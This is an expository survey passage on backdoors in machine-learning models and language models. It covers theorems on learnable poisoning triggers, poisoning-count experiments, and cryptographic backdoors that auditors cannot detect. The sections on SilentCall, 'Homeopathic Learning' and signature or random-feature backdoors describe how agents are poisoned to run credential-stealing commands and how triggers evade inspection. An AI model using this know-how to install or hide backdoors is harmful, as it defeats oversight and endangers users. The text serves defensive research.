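Kaneko proved a theorem based on the observation that a model must learn its trigger. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 when x is a trigger, and let B be an efficient test that determines from a model's behaviour on an input whether the backdoor fires. An installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of non-triggers.

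An installation is poisoning-based if the rule reaches the model only through labels. The attacker draws training inputs independently from a distribution D and labels each input x with V(x). The attacker may choose D with the rule in mind, for example by making half of the inputs triggers, and may also run the training, but the architecture, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The error rates must also be defined over inputs from D.

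The lemma is that any polynomial-time procedure of this kind is a learning algorithm for V. Write Train(S) for the model that results from a labelled sample S, and define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Computing h means training the model, running it on x and checking whether the backdoor fires. Each of these steps takes polynomial time. Since h depends on the rule only through the labelled sample, it meets the definition of a learner. Its mistakes are the model's mistakes, so

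Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

If the model misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, h is wrong at most 5% of the time.

An attacker would like a backdoor to have the asymmetry of a digital signature. Kaneko defines a backdoor as having this asymmetry if an efficient poisoning-based procedure reliably installs it from polynomially many examples, while every efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples has only a negligible chance of approximating the rule. By the lemma, no backdoor can meet both conditions, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the attacker's training procedure and obtain h.

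Poisoning can therefore install the rule only if some efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. In that case, the defender can reconstruct the rule with no more examples than the attacker needed.

A secret key does not change the conclusion. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender with white-box access can read it from the input. Otherwise, the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the lemma applies. The result also extends to training data that an efficient algorithm could compute from labelled examples, such as the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to train models on human preferences.

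The proof requires limits on both missed triggers and misbehavior on other inputs. A model that misbehaves on every input succeeds on every trigger without having learned any rule, so the defender learns nothing from installing it.

Parities fall on the learnable side of the dichotomy, because Gaussian elimination learns them efficiently from exact labels. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to them. But the lemma can be applied to a particular training procedure, so if ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn a parity, it cannot install one either. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because a defender with exact labels could solve for the parity while the attacker's fine-tuning still did no better than chance.

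### Tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to say yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This task differs slightly from rerunning the attacker's procedure, so the theorem does not guarantee that the defender will succeed as early as the attacker.

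The experiment on lists of sixteen numbers compared a rule that depends on one secret position with a rule that depends on a dense key, a secret weight for every position. Recovering the dense key is a case of learning with rounding, a relative of the learning-with-errors problem. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment tests whether gradient training can find the rule, not whether every algorithm would fail. These are the ranges of accuracy over the four models, where 50% is chance:

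| Triggers in training | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the dense key, the models produced the hostile sentence on 8 to 30% of new triggers, but almost equally often on new non-triggers. Someone who measured only the success rate on triggers might have mistaken this for a weak backdoor.

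No study has installed a true high-order parity trigger in a large language model through training data, and the dense key is the closest that published experiments have come. The claim that poisoning cannot install one rests on the theory of gradient training, small-scale experiments with parities and Kaneko's result for a related rule. The failure with the dense key was shown only for samples of up to 10,000 triggers and one fine-tuning method.

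In Kaneko's second experiment, each trigger was a conjunction of 1 to 10 strings, all of which had to appear in an otherwise ordinary instruction. The non-triggers included instructions with only some of the strings. Kaneko recorded the smallest sample, out of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, at which the error on new inputs fell to 5%. Attacker and defender both needed more examples as the number of strings grew. For every number of strings, the attacker's median requirement was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. One step is a factor of about three, so the experiment would not reveal a smaller gap.

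In a variant of this experiment, the defender's labels came from the backdoored model's responses instead of the true rule. Kaneko ran Piccolo, a trigger inversion method, on the model to get candidate strings, combined them into likely triggers, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary inputs for the model to label. For one or two strings, this worked as well as using true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine strings, some of the five repetitions failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

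The defender used the same learning method throughout, so the failures came from the data. They probably occurred because an input with only nine of the ten strings gets a normal answer, so an inversion that misses even one string produces near misses and few or no triggers. A defender with good examples could still learn all ten strings.

The last experiment covered three published attacks whose triggers are more diffuse than a set of strings. Each used 10,000 triggers, and the results are averages over the four models:

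| Attack | Trigger | Fires on triggers | Fires on non-triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | Word statistics | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, and their triggers look natural. But the defender learned the trigger rules about as well as the backdoored models did. All three backdoors also fired on a noticeable share of non-triggers, which would make them hard to keep secret in a widely used model.

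### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that these could come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident, but a defender may have none before the first incident. For example, logs of ordinary requests will almost never contain a trigger for the conjunction of 30 features.

The defender in the proof also has the test B, which recognises the hidden behaviour. The defender can therefore judge any input without labelled examples, by running the suspect model on it and applying B. This method has the same error rates and works for every installation channel, so the more substantial half of the theorem is the limit it places on attackers. If the hidden behaviour looks like an ordinary mistake, the defender may not have a usable test, but could still train a classifier on labelled examples, as in Kaneko's experiments, if someone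 else could supply the labels.

The requirement that training and evaluation use the same distribution excludes several known methods. An attacker could use a curriculum, or training inputs with biased features, to help a network learn a parity that it would not learn from uniform inputs. A defender with uniform inputs could not rerun that procedure. The definition also excludes clean-label attacks, such as the "tell me seriously" backdoor, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to training examples that already have the desired label and later uses it on other inputs. For a parity with exact labels, such methods would add little secrecy, because Gaussian elimination can recover the parity from uniform inputs. They would mainly help the attacker get the parity into the model, which nobody has demonstrated in a large language model.

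Text can also carry more information about a rule than labels do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares two types of poisoned document. Demonstrations are sample conversations in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations are ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that states the rule. After all later training, declarations worked at least as well as demonstrations for every model size and both triggers, and usually much better.

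One trigger was a company's name in a file path, and the paths used for testing did not appear in the poisoned documents. With declarations, an agent with 4 billion parameters ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggering prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The other trigger, a string of unusual characters, reached only 10.5% in the larger model.

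Declarations of rules this simple do not undermine the theorem. A defender could infer the rule from labelled examples and write similar documents, so the extension to data that an efficient algorithm can compute from labels covers these documents. The same is true of a parity with exact labels. The documents would be more informative than the defender's data only if the rule were hard to learn from examples. The model would then have to apply the rule from its description, and no experiment has tested this with a parity or a cryptographic key. Anyone who found and read such documents would also learn the secret.

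### How many poisoned examples a trigger needs

The theorem compares the number of examples that attackers and defenders need, but does not give the actual numbers. For simple triggers, an attacker may need very few. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents paired a trigger string with random text, to make the models produce gibberish whenever the string appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

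The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. The models also rarely responded to similar but incorrect triggers. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made the attack less efficient, and the researchers suggest that its success depends on the number of successive updates that include some poison.

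Other triggers that depend on a single feature need similar or smaller numbers of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) used a single word as the trigger, and its poisoned examples answered harmful requests with only the word "Sure". The attack's success levelled off at about 50 examples, largely regardless of dataset size. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger and needed as few as 90 examples to make a model misclassify long inputs.

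In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a higher threshold. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a command that steals the user's credentials whenever the date in its system prompt was in 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggers. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

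Near the threshold, the result depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same numbers of examples ended with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their backdoors fired on from 23% to 99.7% of triggers. A developer who monitored only the loss would not have noticed the difference.

These counts are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and use different criteria for success. All of them are for triggers of order 1. The near-constant-number experiments leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poison, and the higher threshold for credential theft is consistent with that. The complexity of the trigger also matters, even among triggers of order 1. With Kaneko's rule about one secret position, 1,000 triggers brought the models to only 68–83% accuracy. A count of 250 documents is therefore not a reliable guide to what a complicated trigger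 would need, and there is no measured count for a high-order parity.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean examples help the attacker keep a backdoor hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by a date. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

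Clean data can even make the backdoor appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to speak only German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers, but models can pass on traits to other copies of the same model through such data, an effect known as subliminal learning. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these answers. The fine-tuned copy never spoke German in ordinary conversation, even to Michael.

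Next they mixed the same 5,000 answers with 100,000 number lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users. The resulting model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those with another name or no name. Longer training on the poisoned answers alone did not have this effect, and with twenty times as many poisoned answers, the model responded in German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero for all-clean and all-poisoned data and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned.

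The explanation relates to how often the tokens in a conjunction appear. If every training example mentions Michael, the name cannot correlate with anything, so the model cannot tell whether the trait goes with the name or with the task of continuing lists. Clean lists for other users let the model distinguish the two. Removing the names from the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

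Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The expected strength of the trait on conversational prompts that contain the trigger, as a fraction of its full strength, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a is how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task, and c is how strongly it resists attributing the trait to the trigger. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because a whole task is a more prominent feature than a name. Without contrasting data, the learner therefore attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation.

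With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean examples have q = 0, so they leave L at 0.03. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, so clean data cannot entirely replace poisoned data. In the German experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned answers even with 100,000 clean ones.

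The effect is not limited to subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Hidden behaviour | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic bird names, for Michael | Bird names still in use, for others | 19th-century persona | at most 10% | 72% |
| Gaming a grading script, under a prompt that asks for it | Honest answers under a normal prompt | Misaligned answers to general questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
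| Digits 0–4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | The same digits without the patch, correctly labelled | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The percentages are rates with the trigger present, and the bird-name figures are for Qwen3-8B. The increase in misaligned answers is much smaller than the others, and the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time. The digit experiment used a small image classifier, which makes it easier to rule out that extra data of any kind would have had the same effect. When the researchers added correctly labelled images of other digits instead, the rate fell to 6.2%.

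These results are consistent with the finding that clean data makes little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In the earlier experiments, the poison worked without additional contrast, and most of the clean data did not closely resemble the poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor also failed when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. Clean data eventually weakened the backdoor again, once batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

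It is unclear how general the phenomenon is. Most of the experiments used two small language models fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Gemma-3-4b learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, which the regression model does not explain. The German backdoor did not appear when the researchers replaced the adaptive optimiser AdamW with plain gradient descent.

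Kaneko's theorem does not directly cover the German backdoor either, because the training inputs are requests for numbers and the test inputs are conversations. The trigger is still just the name Michael, which anyone with a few labelled conversations could work out. Finding the poisoned examples before training is much harder. A filter would have only lists of numbers to check, and a developer who fine-tuned a trial model on the suspicious examples alone would get a model that speaks English to everyone. The trial would reveal the backdoor only if it included clean examples of the same task and someone mentioned Michael when testing the model.

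## Triggers that cannot be found by querying the model

An attacker who supplies a finished model can write the test for the trigger directly into the network instead of teaching it through examples, so the limits that Kaneko proved for poisoned labels do not apply. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues designed a backdoor of this kind that no efficient auditor can find by querying the model, provided that secure digital signatures exist.

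In the loan example, a dishonest company called Snoogle trains a classifier for a bank and sells applicants the changes to their profiles that guarantee approval, calling this a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications held back from training, but this test does not reveal the service.

### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

The definition involves three procedures, each of which must run in polynomial time:

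- Train, the honest procedure, takes labelled data and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 (approve) or −1 (reject).
- Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′.

The altered input must satisfy two conditions:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

A cleaned application must therefore stay within a distance γ of the original and reverse the model's decision. In a version for models that output a score between −1 and 1, the key holder chooses which extreme the score moves to.

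Now let A be an auditor's test, meaning any polynomial-time algorithm that queries a model and then either flags it or passes it. The test may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every such test and every data distribution, the difference

|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]|

is negligible in n, a security parameter that sets the size of the key. For white-box undetectability, the test also receives the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker form as well, for auditors who see only averages such as the model's error rate, much as an SQ learner does.

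The backdoored model is compared with the model Train would have produced. If honest training yields a biased model, an undetectable backdoored model will have the same bias. If honest training yields an accurate model, triggers must be very rare among ordinary inputs, because otherwise the bank would notice the extra mistakes.

### Why rarity is not enough

A rare trigger can go undetected by an auditor who can only send queries, even without cryptography. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a random set of triggers that includes each input with probability ε. An auditor who makes m queries finds a trigger with probability at most mε, no matter how the auditor chooses them. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a billion queries have less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of finding one. The checksum backdoor, which activates only if many parities all match their secret values,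 is hard to find with queries for the same reason.

But randomly chosen triggers are just as rare after deployment. Srivastava shows that their expected share is ε under any distribution of inputs, so nobody will trigger the backdoor in practice without information that the auditor lacks. A secret key can provide that information. Trapdoor one-way functions are one-way functions that are easy to invert with such a key. Srivastava proves that, if these functions exist, every input in deployment can be a trigger while an efficient evaluator without the key has only a negligible advantage in telling the model from a safe one.

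The simplest key is a password, a single secret value that activates the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that anyone who sees this value once can create as many triggers as they like, so its design also requires a digital signature specific to each input.

### How digital signatures work

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature σ for a message m, and anyone can use the verification key to check whether σ is valid for m. Because the signature depends on the message, a forger cannot copy it from one message to another.

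Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme makes signatures easy to check but hard to forge. Let f be a one-way function, and suppose the only possible messages are "yes" and "no". The signer picks two long random strings, a and b, keeps them secret, and publishes f(a) and f(b). To sign "yes", the signer reveals a, and to sign "no", the signer reveals b. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to the revealed string and comparing the result with the published value. But someone who has seen only a cannot sign "no" without finding a string that f maps to f(b), which means inverting f.

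A Lamport key can safely sign only one message. Later schemes can sign any number of messages, and John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build one. The standard security requirement is that a forger who has the verification key, and can request signatures on many messages of their choice, still has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid pair of message and signature.

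### A model that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as a string of bits with three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a block σ of n bits. Their backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model contains the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. In the loan example, w could hold the applicant's name, income and address and the leading digits of the requested amount. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves w unchanged.

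The input must have room for the signature. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, but the last three digits of a loan amount hold only about ten bits, so a real application form would need other fields where small changes go unnoticed. Images have far more room. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255, and an attacker could store a 512-bit signature by changing 512 of them by at most 1 each.

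### Turning an auditor into a forger

The proof of undetectability shows how to use any successful auditor to forge signatures. Suppose an auditor's test flags 60% of backdoored models but only 10% of honest ones. A forger who has nothing but the verification key can proceed as follows:

1. Train an honest model h and add the signature check to it, which requires only the verification key.
2. Run the auditor's test on the resulting model and answer its queries.
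3. Check every query for a valid signature, and stop when one turns up.

Until the test submits a valid signature, h and h̃ give identical answers, so the test behaves in exactly the same way on both. The gap of 50 percentage points can therefore come only from runs in which the test submits a valid signature. It follows that the forger succeeds at least half the time. In general,

|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]| ≤ Pr[A submits a valid signature],

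and the security of the signature scheme makes the right-hand side negligible.

The argument works for any model h and any strategy for choosing queries. It also works if the auditor has the original model for comparison, because the forger trained that model and can give it to the auditor. Even then, the auditor cannot find a single input on which the two models differ.

Learning theorists had used the same idea decades earlier. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov studied when a learner benefits from choosing its own examples. They modified a class of logical formulas to require a valid signature in the input. Any query without one gets the answer 0, so a learner who cannot forge signatures gains nothing from queries about inputs it has not already seen as examples. They concluded that, if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, formulas in conjunctive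 normal form (an AND of several ORs) either cannot be learned efficiently even with queries, or can be learned efficiently without them, at least when the formulas and input distributions are not too complex.

### Seeing triggers does not help to make new ones

Suppose Snoogle has cleaned hundreds of applications and the bank obtains the original and cleaned versions of each. A backdoor is non-replicable if having these pairs does not make it easier to clean another application without the key.

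The formal definition compares two attackers who both have the backdoored model. One of them can also choose many inputs and have the key holder activate them. Each attacker tries to produce an input and a nearby altered version on which the model gives a different answer. The definition requires their chances of success to differ by at most a negligible amount. The attacker who receives activated inputs may not submit any of them as the altered version.

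The definition is comparative because most classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the model's answer. Anyone may be able to find these without using the backdoor, so a definition that ruled out all new ones might be impossible to satisfy.

The proof splits the altered inputs that the attacker with activated inputs can produce into two cases. If the altered input contains a valid signature, the attacker has forged that signature. If it does not, it is an ordinary adversarial example, which the attacker could have found without the key holder's help by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into a copy of the model and activating inputs for that copy. Because the example does not depend on a signature, it also works on the original model.

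This means that even if the bank catches hundreds of dishonest customers, it does not learn how to alter another application so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this property prevents defenders as well as attackers from reverse-engineering the backdoor.

### A comparison with parity triggers

The signature backdoor withstands attacks that easily expose a parity. Flipping one feature at a time reveals a parity's secret set. *Lecture 16* (Rubinfeld and Hasenplaugh, 2012) shows that, with repeated comparisons, this works whenever the model agrees with the parity on clearly more than three quarters of inputs. With the signature backdoor, the signature check rejects every input the auditor can construct, so these comparisons reveal nothing about the trigger.

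The checksum falls between the two. Querying the model does not reveal its triggers, but every triggering input satisfies the same set of linear equations, so a defender with enough varied triggers can work out the equations and use them to make new triggers.

| What an efficient defender has | Parity | Checksum | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen queries | Recovers the rule | Finds no trigger | Finds no trigger |
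| Many varied triggers | Recovers the rule | Recovers the rule | Cannot make a new trigger |
| The weights | Recovers the rule | Can copy the rule | Can see the check, but cannot make a trigger |

The statistical query (SQ) lower bound for parities needs no unproved assumption, but it limits only learners that work with averages, so it cannot justify the claim that no auditor could find a trigger. The signature result limits every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that choose their queries, but it assumes that one-way functions exist, and it does not show what gradient training can learn.

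### Certifying robustness and privacy

The backdoor also limits what anyone can certify about a model from queries. Suppose an ideal training procedure always produces a robust classifier, meaning one without adversarial examples. If Snoogle then adds the signature check, every input has a nearby version that gets the opposite answer. A certifier that always judged robustness correctly would accept the original model and reject the new one. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that it would therefore detect the backdoor, which contradicts undetectability.

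A query-based certifier that accepts the honest model 30% of the time must accept the backdoored model almost exactly as often. Allowing the certifier to reject some robust models therefore does not solve the problem, because a certifier that almost never approves a vulnerable model must also reject nearly every robust one.

This conclusion applies only to changes large enough to insert a signature, so it does not rule out certificates for smaller changes. It also applies only to certifiers that cannot read the weights. To rule out those that can, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on their random-feature constructions, which hide the backdoor in the weights.

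Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, extend the argument to differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's record has little effect on the distribution of a training algorithm's output. They describe a training service that runs a private algorithm unless the submitted dataset contains a valid signature, in which case it runs one that need not protect privacy. In another version, a deployed model returns its entire training set when given a signed input. An auditor who can only send queries cannot distinguish either service from an honest one, and so cannot verify any guarantee of differential privacy.

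In their solution, the trainer proves through an interactive protocol that it carried out the required steps, without revealing the data or the model. For convex problems, optimisation problems in which any local minimum is also a global one, they designed a private training algorithm that takes less computation to verify than to run. The verifier checks only as many gradients as there are records in the dataset. For a logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. However, such a protocol requires the trainer's cooperation, so someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use it.

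### What the weights reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The check runs alongside the original network, and a switch at the end selects which of their outputs to use. For some signature schemes, the check needs only four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has at least four. The researchers suggest that such a check might look fairly natural but do not prove it.

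An auditor who can see the signature check still cannot find a trigger. The forger in the proof needs only the verification key to build the whole backdoored network, so it can show the auditor every weight. If the auditor could use those weights to find a trigger, they would again be forging a signature. Trigger inversion therefore fails, however closely the defender studies the network.

This reply gives the attacker less protection in practice than it may seem to. A bank that discovers the check can refuse the model without needing a working trigger to justify the decision. If the bank extracts the verification key, it has fully reconstructed the trigger rule, even though it cannot produce an input that satisfies it. It can then search its records for applications with valid signatures and identify Snoogle's customers. It can also run the same search on new applications as they arrive,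 a task that Christiano and colleagues treat separately from detecting the backdoor.

All this depends on recognising the check among the model's other weights. An attacker could try to disguise it, and the proof for the signature backdoor does not establish whether this would work.

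## Triggers that cannot be found by reading the weights

A bank that can read the weights of Snoogle's loan classifier may recognise the signature check, because honest training would not produce one. A backdoor can escape this kind of inspection only if honest training could also have produced the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues built such backdoors for two kinds of small network whose first layer consists of random numbers. Their attacker tampers only with the source of those numbers.

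### A network of random cosines

Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007, turns each input into a long list of cosines and fits a linear classifier to the list:

h(x) = sign of ∑ w_i·cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

Each g_i is a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and each b_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights w_i. It can use any method of fitting a linear classifier, including methods designed to make the classifier robust.

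The quantity g_i·x + b_i counts turns around a circle. Adding whole turns leaves the cosine unchanged, while an extra half turn reverses its sign. Snoogle picks a secret vector s as the backdoor key and draws every g_i from a doctored distribution in which g_i·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −12.5. For any application x,

cos(2π(g_i·(x + s) + b_i)) ≈ −cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

Adding s reverses every term of the sum, and therefore the decision. The proof assumes that the original score is not extremely close to zero, where small approximation errors could affect the decision.

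The key has d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)), where the attacker chooses the constant c. If c = 2 and the input is a colour photograph stored as d = 150,528 numbers, adding the key changes only 388 of them.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable relies on Snoogle training honestly after it draws the vectors g_i. If an efficient test could tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones, anyone could use it to tell doctored vectors from Gaussian ones, by training a classifier with the vectors and running the test on it. This remains true if Snoogle publishes all its random numbers. The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data, but the backdoored model would still pass unless the bank also verified where the random numbers came from.

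### The link to noisy parities

The doctored vectors come from a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE). An LWE problem consists of many equations of the form

a·s + e = b (mod q),

each with a known random vector a, a known result b and a small unknown error e. The task is to find the secret vector s. When q is 2, an error flips a label, and the equations are the noisy parities that defeat Gaussian elimination. For suitable larger q, Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for random instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. The scheme is therefore at least as secure as the hardest lattices, not just typical ones.

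Continuous LWE uses real numbers modulo 1:

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1).

Here y is a Gaussian vector, u is a secret unit vector, and γ is at least 2√d, where d is the number of coordinates the key uses. The task is to distinguish the values of z from random numbers between 0 and 1. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that this task is also as hard as worst-case lattice problems. Snoogle in effect keeps only the vectors y for which z is close to ½, and its key is s = γu. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call them Gaussian pancakes.

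As with a parity, a nearly correct guess at the key is almost useless. Suppose the key uses 100 coordinates and has length 20. An auditor can test a guess s′ by averaging cos(2π g_i·s′) over the network's vectors. If the guess is right, the average is −1. If the guess differs from the key by a vector of length 1, which is 5% of the key's length, the expected average is about −3 × 10⁻⁹, and the auditor would need roughly 10¹⁷ vectors to distinguish that from zero.

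Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier proofs that statistical query (SQ) learners need more than polynomially many queries for closely related hidden-direction problems. Polynomially many vectors contain enough information to solve these problems, so the difficulty is computational. Spectral defences, which look for directions in which a model's internal values vary unusually, also fail, because the layers along the secret direction are so close together that the overall spread in that direction is almost the same as in any other.

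A sparse key lets an attacker change fewer pixels, but it weakens the proof's guarantee. For the photograph, the proof shows only that detection is at least as hard as a lattice problem in about 388 dimensions, rather than 150,528.

### Hiding extra variance in a few coordinates

Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoored a network of random ReLU units. The honest version draws Gaussian vectors g_i, averages ReLU(g_i·x) over all units, and approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold. Training sets only the threshold. The backdoored version draws the vectors from a Gaussian distribution with covariance

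I + θssᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and s is a secret vector of length 1. The variance is 1 + θ along s and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The vector s has k = d^α nonzero coordinates, with α below ½.

Deciding whether the vectors have extra variance along some sparse direction is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). When there are about as many vectors as dimensions, the measured variance differs widely between directions by chance, which can hide the extra variance. Searching only sparse directions would be more sensitive, but there are too many to check. With 512 dimensions and 22 nonzero coordinates, the auditor would have to consider about 2 × 10³⁸ sets of coordinates.

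The key holder uses the backdoor by adding λs to an input. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), which is about 0.40 for an input of length 1. If θ = 1 and λ = 2, adding λs raises the standard deviation to about 3 and the average to about 1.20. The backdoor can only turn rejections into approvals.

The key gives less of an advantage than these figures suggest. In a wide honest network, the average depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so anyone can raise it from 0.40 to 0.89 without the key by adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to x. The secret direction amplifies this effect. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction, which they present to show that their approach is general.

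### Obfuscated networks

Both constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer, and in both, anyone who sees a single input before and after the backdoor is activated can recover the key. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* removes these limits by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them, to protect trade secrets and private training data.

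The developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The conversions round numbers, so the final network only approximates the original. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

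Before obfuscating the circuit, the attacker modifies it using a pseudorandom generator. This function stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The attacker picks a secret seed of, say, 128 bits and stores only the resulting string of 256 bits in the circuit. The backdoor activates if the least significant bits of the input contain both a seed that generates this string and a valid signature of the rest of the input.

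The proof that nobody can detect the change compares three circuits:

1. The backdoored circuit contains the string generated from the attacker's seed.
2. An intermediate circuit contains a truly random string instead. An efficient test that noticed the replacement would break the generator.
3. The honest circuit has no backdoor. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random string almost certainly has no seed. The backdoor in the intermediate circuit can then never open, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable, once they are padded to the same size.

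Because of the signature, the backdoor is non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left as an open problem for natural training procedures. The key holder can also use the backdoor to switch to any other program of suitable size, not just to control one decision. For a language model, that program could be a malicious model. Prompts have no insignificant bits, so the paper uses steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, to put the seed and signature into a prompt.

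This backdoor remains theoretical because, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, existing methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use. They also note that even the models without the backdoor have to contain obfuscated circuits in this construction. A bank can therefore avoid this backdoor by refusing any obfuscated network, without determining whether the network is backdoored.

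### A backdoor with almost no statistical trace

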